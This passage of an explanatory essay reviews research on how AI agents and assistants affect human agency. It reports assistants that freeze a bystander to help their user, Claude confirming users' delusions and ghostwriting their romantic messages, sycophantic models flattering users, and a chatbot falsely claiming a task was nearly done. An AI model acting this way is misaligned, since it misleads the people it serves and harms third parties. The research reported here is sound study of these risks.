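λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

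For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a head office that can follow only 20 of them needs coordination to make effort about 6 times as productive. If AI lets it follow all 100, it needs coordination to make effort only 1.2 times as productive. Managers who own their cafés still have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, but this advantage matters less as the head office also learns what the neighbourhood likes.

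Companies used computers to centralize decisions before modern AI. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The share of American retail sales going to the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% recently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking concentration to spending on information technology, but these trends have other causes too, and none of this evidence comes from AI agents. They acknowledge that some knowledge will remain hard to record, that people may want humans to make certain decisions and that the law can keep control dispersed.

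Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* explains Coase's theory that companies exist because using markets is costly and organizing work inside a firm is often cheaper. By that theory, firms should shrink if AI makes contracts cheaper and grow if it makes supervision cheaper. AI seems likely to do both, so cheaper bargaining doesn't guarantee that most people will become independent bargainers.

Krier's proposal might even help people who want central control. His agents would turn people's unspoken wishes, such as quiet for a newborn's nap, into prices that machines can read, and Hayek thought no central office could collect that kind of knowledge. Krier wants users to control these profiles and suggests encryption that would let agents bargain without revealing them. If that protection failed, whoever gathered the data would know more about a town than its council does.

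### Bystanders

An agent can serve its user faithfully and still reduce other people's power. A manager's scheduling assistant might book every convenient meeting room weeks ahead, leaving her colleagues with nowhere to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this bystander disempowerment. In its simulations, a user and a bystander on a small grid each tried to reach changing goals while an AI assistant moved boxes to help the user.

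Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's influence by how much the bystander's actions affected where things stood three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered whenever that influence was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Some assistants learned to increase the user's influence, while others worked out the user's goal and helped reach it. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander, in 100 random layouts per row.

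| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's influence | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%, so most of these figures don't show a strong tendency to do harm, though the 96% does. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever she might get in the user's way. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped behind a box, and the assistant never moved it. She was worse off than with an assistant that acted at random, which might have freed her by accident, but probably no worse off than with no assistant.

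When Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to value both people's influence, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where she had previously lost, with no clear change in the rest. The user reached fewer of her own goals as a result. Companies that sell assistants may be reluctant to offer one that does less for its owner.

Krier could answer that these bystanders had no agents. Under his plan, the colleagues' agents would demand payment for the lost meeting rooms, and the manager's agent would book fewer of them. That is a good reason to give everyone an agent, but the colleagues' agents help only if the manager's agent has to bargain with them. If the office rules let whoever books first keep the room, the manager's agent can ignore them.

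### Something to bargain with

Agents would therefore empower people only if they were loyal to their users, roughly as good as the agents they faced, and able to invoke rights the other side had to respect. Subsidies and independent testing could help with quality and loyalty, but even an agent that negotiates well cannot create those rights.

The employees in Project Deal had such rights because they owned their bikes and could decline to sell. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes agents that would let individual artists and writers sell AI companies permission to use their work. Negotiating with each of them now costs too much. An illustrator's agent could ask for payment because copyright gives her some power to refuse. If courts decided that AI companies could train on her pictures without permission, the agent would have little to sell.

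Workers whom AI might replace are in a weaker position, since most have no right to keep their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers giving each of them an agent, along with property rights over the data that trains AI. In its model, firms automate more than is best for everyone as a group. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it, because some of the harm falls outside the firm. The firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement, even if negotiating cost nothing. Someone would have to enforce the limit, and a government is the obvious candidate. So people would still need influence over their government, however good their agents were.

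## What conversations with AI assistants do to their users

Few people have an AI agent to bargain for them yet, but hundreds of millions talk to an AI assistant, and many believe it has given them more control over their lives. Their belief alone doesn't show that it has, since the employees in Anthropic's market didn't seem to notice when a weaker agent cost them money. Researchers have studied both what users feel and what happens in their conversations, but in different groups of people.

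### Users who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Google, which makes one of the chatbots the participants used, paid for the study. Between April and June 2025, participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In each city, four participants had a second interview, each joined by a friend or relative, which gave the researchers some check on what participants claimed.

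Participants most often reported that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Get tasks done | Identifying a door part from a photograph |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Talking through questions in philosophy |
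| Affective | Understand and manage feelings | Calming down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Preparing for an interviewer's personality |
| Structural | Deal with complex systems and institutions | Judging the clinicians who treat an autistic son |

Participants reported fewer structural gains than any other kind. Those gains mostly involved finding a way through an institution, and participants generally did not feel that AI gave them more influence over the labour market, the government or AI itself. One German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. These users therefore felt much the same split between individual and collective agency that divides the AI companies from Kulveit and colleagues.

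People with unstable lives gained the most. Angela, an American with several jobs, had recently lost a parent and was estranged from her family and friends. She said her former best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner, reverse her prediabetes and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used AI mostly for paperwork and saw it as only a tool. The objectors would expect this pattern, because free advice is most valuable to people who have nobody else to ask. But those people also have the fewest friends to tell them when the advice is bad.

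None of this proves that the feeling was accurate. Angela might have left her partner anyway, and the study did not compare her with similar people who didn't use AI. It also recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so it would have missed anyone who had tried one and given up. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may come with a loss of abilities that people will need later.

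Users also stayed loyal after serious failures. Rhonda, who owns a small business, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It kept telling her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She continued to use it because she believed it had helped her escape a religious cult and had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. If the chatbot did help her leave a cult, that is a large gain in her power to leave, and it easily outweighs the failed presentation. But nobody can check the percentages, and a user who judges a tool by how capable it makes her feel may be slow to notice when it stops helping.

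### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues had 1.5 million conversations that users held with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, but knew nothing about those users' lives. Two of the paper's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The other two did the work at Anthropic.

The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her to put jobs before nature when she cares more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, and she might send it because she is busy.

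A transcript seldom reveals what a person deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the risk of disempowerment rather than whether it occurred. A patient who depends on a doctor for information and prescriptions faces the same kind of risk, but loses nothing if the doctor acts as the patient would want.

A small AI model first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three distortions. It graded the risk to a user's actions as mild if the user asked whether to send a message now, and as severe if the user handed over many decisions in several areas of life. It also graded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable. Finally, it summarized groups of similar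 conversations so the researchers could see patterns without reading private chats.

| What the model found | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk to beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk to value judgments, or to actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
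| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |

The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rates.

In the worst cases, Claude told users that their suspicions of being stalked by government agencies were "CONFIRMED". It also wrote people's romantic messages for them, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who had sent such messages came back to say they regretted it, and one typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

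These figures favour the objectors. Severe cases are rare, and even among conversations about relationships, more than nine in ten showed no moderate or severe risk. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. But friends, horoscopes and talk radio also mislead people, and the study doesn't compare Claude with them.

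The true rates could be higher or lower. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but even small errors matter when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly graded one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the severe risks to beliefs it counted would be mistakes. On the other hand, the first screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and most people who regret a message probably don't go back to tell the chatbot. Each conversation also counts once regardless of length, and many of the worst were very long.

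The rates also don't measure how many people are at risk. If conversations that pose a severe risk to a user's beliefs were spread evenly across users, someone who had three conversations a day would have slightly less than one of these a year. They probably aren't spread evenly, since the risk was higher among vulnerable users. But Sharma and colleagues could not link one person's conversations together, so they can't tell whether many users have such conversations occasionally or a few have them often.

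To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before June, but the rise went on for months, so the releases can't be the whole explanation. People had also begun to discuss personal matters more often, but the risk rose within those topics too. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have rated failed code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

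### Why users approved

In the same ratings, and for all three distortions, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Defenders of the idea of masked disempowerment have mostly had to use the examples of kings, oil states and television to argue that people can be pleased while they lose power. Here each conversation has both a measure of satisfaction and a warning sign of lost power, and the two rise together.

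Taken alone, the result is weaker than it sounds. A conversation can put a user's agency at risk without reducing it, and a user who asked for a difficult message and got a good one had reason to be pleased. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

In the conversations that showed signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted against their values gave much lower ratings, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers identified these cases largely by the users' regret. Users seem to have given lower ratings only when they noticed the harm. This pattern is the critics' best evidence from the study, and it doesn't depend on the harm being common.

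Sharma and colleagues also offer a more charitable reading, that the ratings reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People have always asked doctors, priests and older sisters what to do, and have often been relieved to get an answer. When Claude judged who was right in a quarrel, the user had nearly always asked it to. By the study's definition, deferring is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit the person's values. If a tired woman wants somebody else to choose her health insurance and gets a sensible choice, she has lost nothing, and refusing to choose for her could be called paternalistic.

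If people really want to defer, they should still approve a month later, when they know how the advice turned out and what else they could have done. If they mostly enjoyed being agreed with, their approval should fade. A thumbs up at the end of a chat can't distinguish between the two readings.

Ratings also matter because companies train AI models partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program whose scores steer an assistant's training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad replies, collected 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the highest-scoring ones. Its picks were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the rest. So this part of Anthropic's training doesn't seem to push assistants strongly toward or away from disempowering replies, whereas training on raw thumbs-up ratings might favor them.

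### Flattery in randomized trials

Experiments can show whether an assistant changed its users or whether people already in trouble sought it out, which transcripts can't. Several have tested sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On posts from a forum where strangers judge quarrels, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

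In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who heard approval rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also thought more highly of the replies and were more inclined to use the AI again. In another experiment, people who believed their advice came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

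Cheng and colleagues had no neutral AI for comparison, so some of that difference may have come from the disapproving AI making participants humbler, as well as the flattering AI making them prouder. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made them no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than a conversation with the neutral one.

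Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these flattery experiments. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans had either twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or none. The conversations were about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm there. By the end, people with the flattering AI were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they spent as much time with other people as before.

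When 500 other people tried all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which, 54.6% chose to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they found its advice no more useful than the other participants found the advice of the AI they chose. Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, but many of these users preferred the flattering AI even though they had also tried a blunter one.

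There is less evidence about dependence. The heavier users in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) notes that the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomized trials from 2025, one by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues and one by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, although people in Luettgau's trial readily followed the AI's personal advice. The trials so far have not found the ruin that some critics fear or the transformation that Rhonda and Angela describe.

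### Testing the assistants

Assistants' behaviour can also be tested without real users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each kind, one AI model wrote 500 requests from imaginary users, and another scored the replies out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
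|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Wants help to reach an answer herself | 33.5% |
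| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be, for example, her boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The average scores are low, but they vary widely between models. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models scored 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on value manipulation. Some newer models in the test, including GPT-5, asked clarifying questions far more often than older ones, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to today's assistants, but the drop at Anthropic shows that a company can build an assistant that maintains social boundaries and later release one that mostly fails to.

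Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between supporting agency and following instructions, as companies train assistants to do. Suppose a user says she is too stressed to decide whether to leave her job and will do whatever the assistant tells her. An obedient assistant chooses for her, which lowers its score. xAI's Grok did well on the four behaviours that are mostly consistent with obedience. It came last on leaving decisions to the user and keeping its distance, the two behaviours that most require an assistant to resist the user.

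But obedience often helps the user. In the learning test, the student asks the assistant not to tell her the answer, and the typical model explained the problem and then told her anyway. The lover of palindromes also needs an assistant that takes her at her word. Only some of the low scores come from too much obedience, and those are the most debatable, because it isn't obvious that an adult who asks an assistant to choose for her gains power when it refuses. The 468 people who marked a sample of the replies often disagreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target. A low score describes how a model answers one invented message, and it doesn't show that any real person lost power.

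### What a single chat leaves out

All of these methods cover one person and one assistant, and most cover only one conversation. The definition that Sharma and colleagues use takes a person's situation as given, so a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her circumstances and acts on her own values within them. That is a sensible way to judge a conversation, because Claude didn't cause her imprisonment. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that the range of things people can do will itself shrink, which the definition doesn't cover. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so the low rates in their study are only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment.

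People can lose collective power even when each of their conversations with an assistant goes well. Suppose 5,000 people in a town stop buying the local newspaper because an assistant answers their questions about the council accurately and for free. A grader would find nothing wrong with any of these conversations, but the newspaper closes, and nobody is left to sit through council meetings and gather the information the assistant will need to answer next year's questions.

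A small bias could also matter without being visible in any one chat. If four million undecided voters asked an assistant about a referendum, and its answers raised the yes vote among them from 50% to 51%, the margin would move by 80,000 votes. Researchers could detect this bias in logs only by comparing the answers that a great many similar people received.

Sharma and colleagues describe how personal loss could become collective loss through work. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If competition favours the teams that let the AI decide, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, more of what firms and publishers produce will reflect values that nobody on the staff holds. Employees might still rate their assistants highly, so to detect this change, researchers would have to follow what the firms produced over several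 years and ask employees whether they endorsed it.
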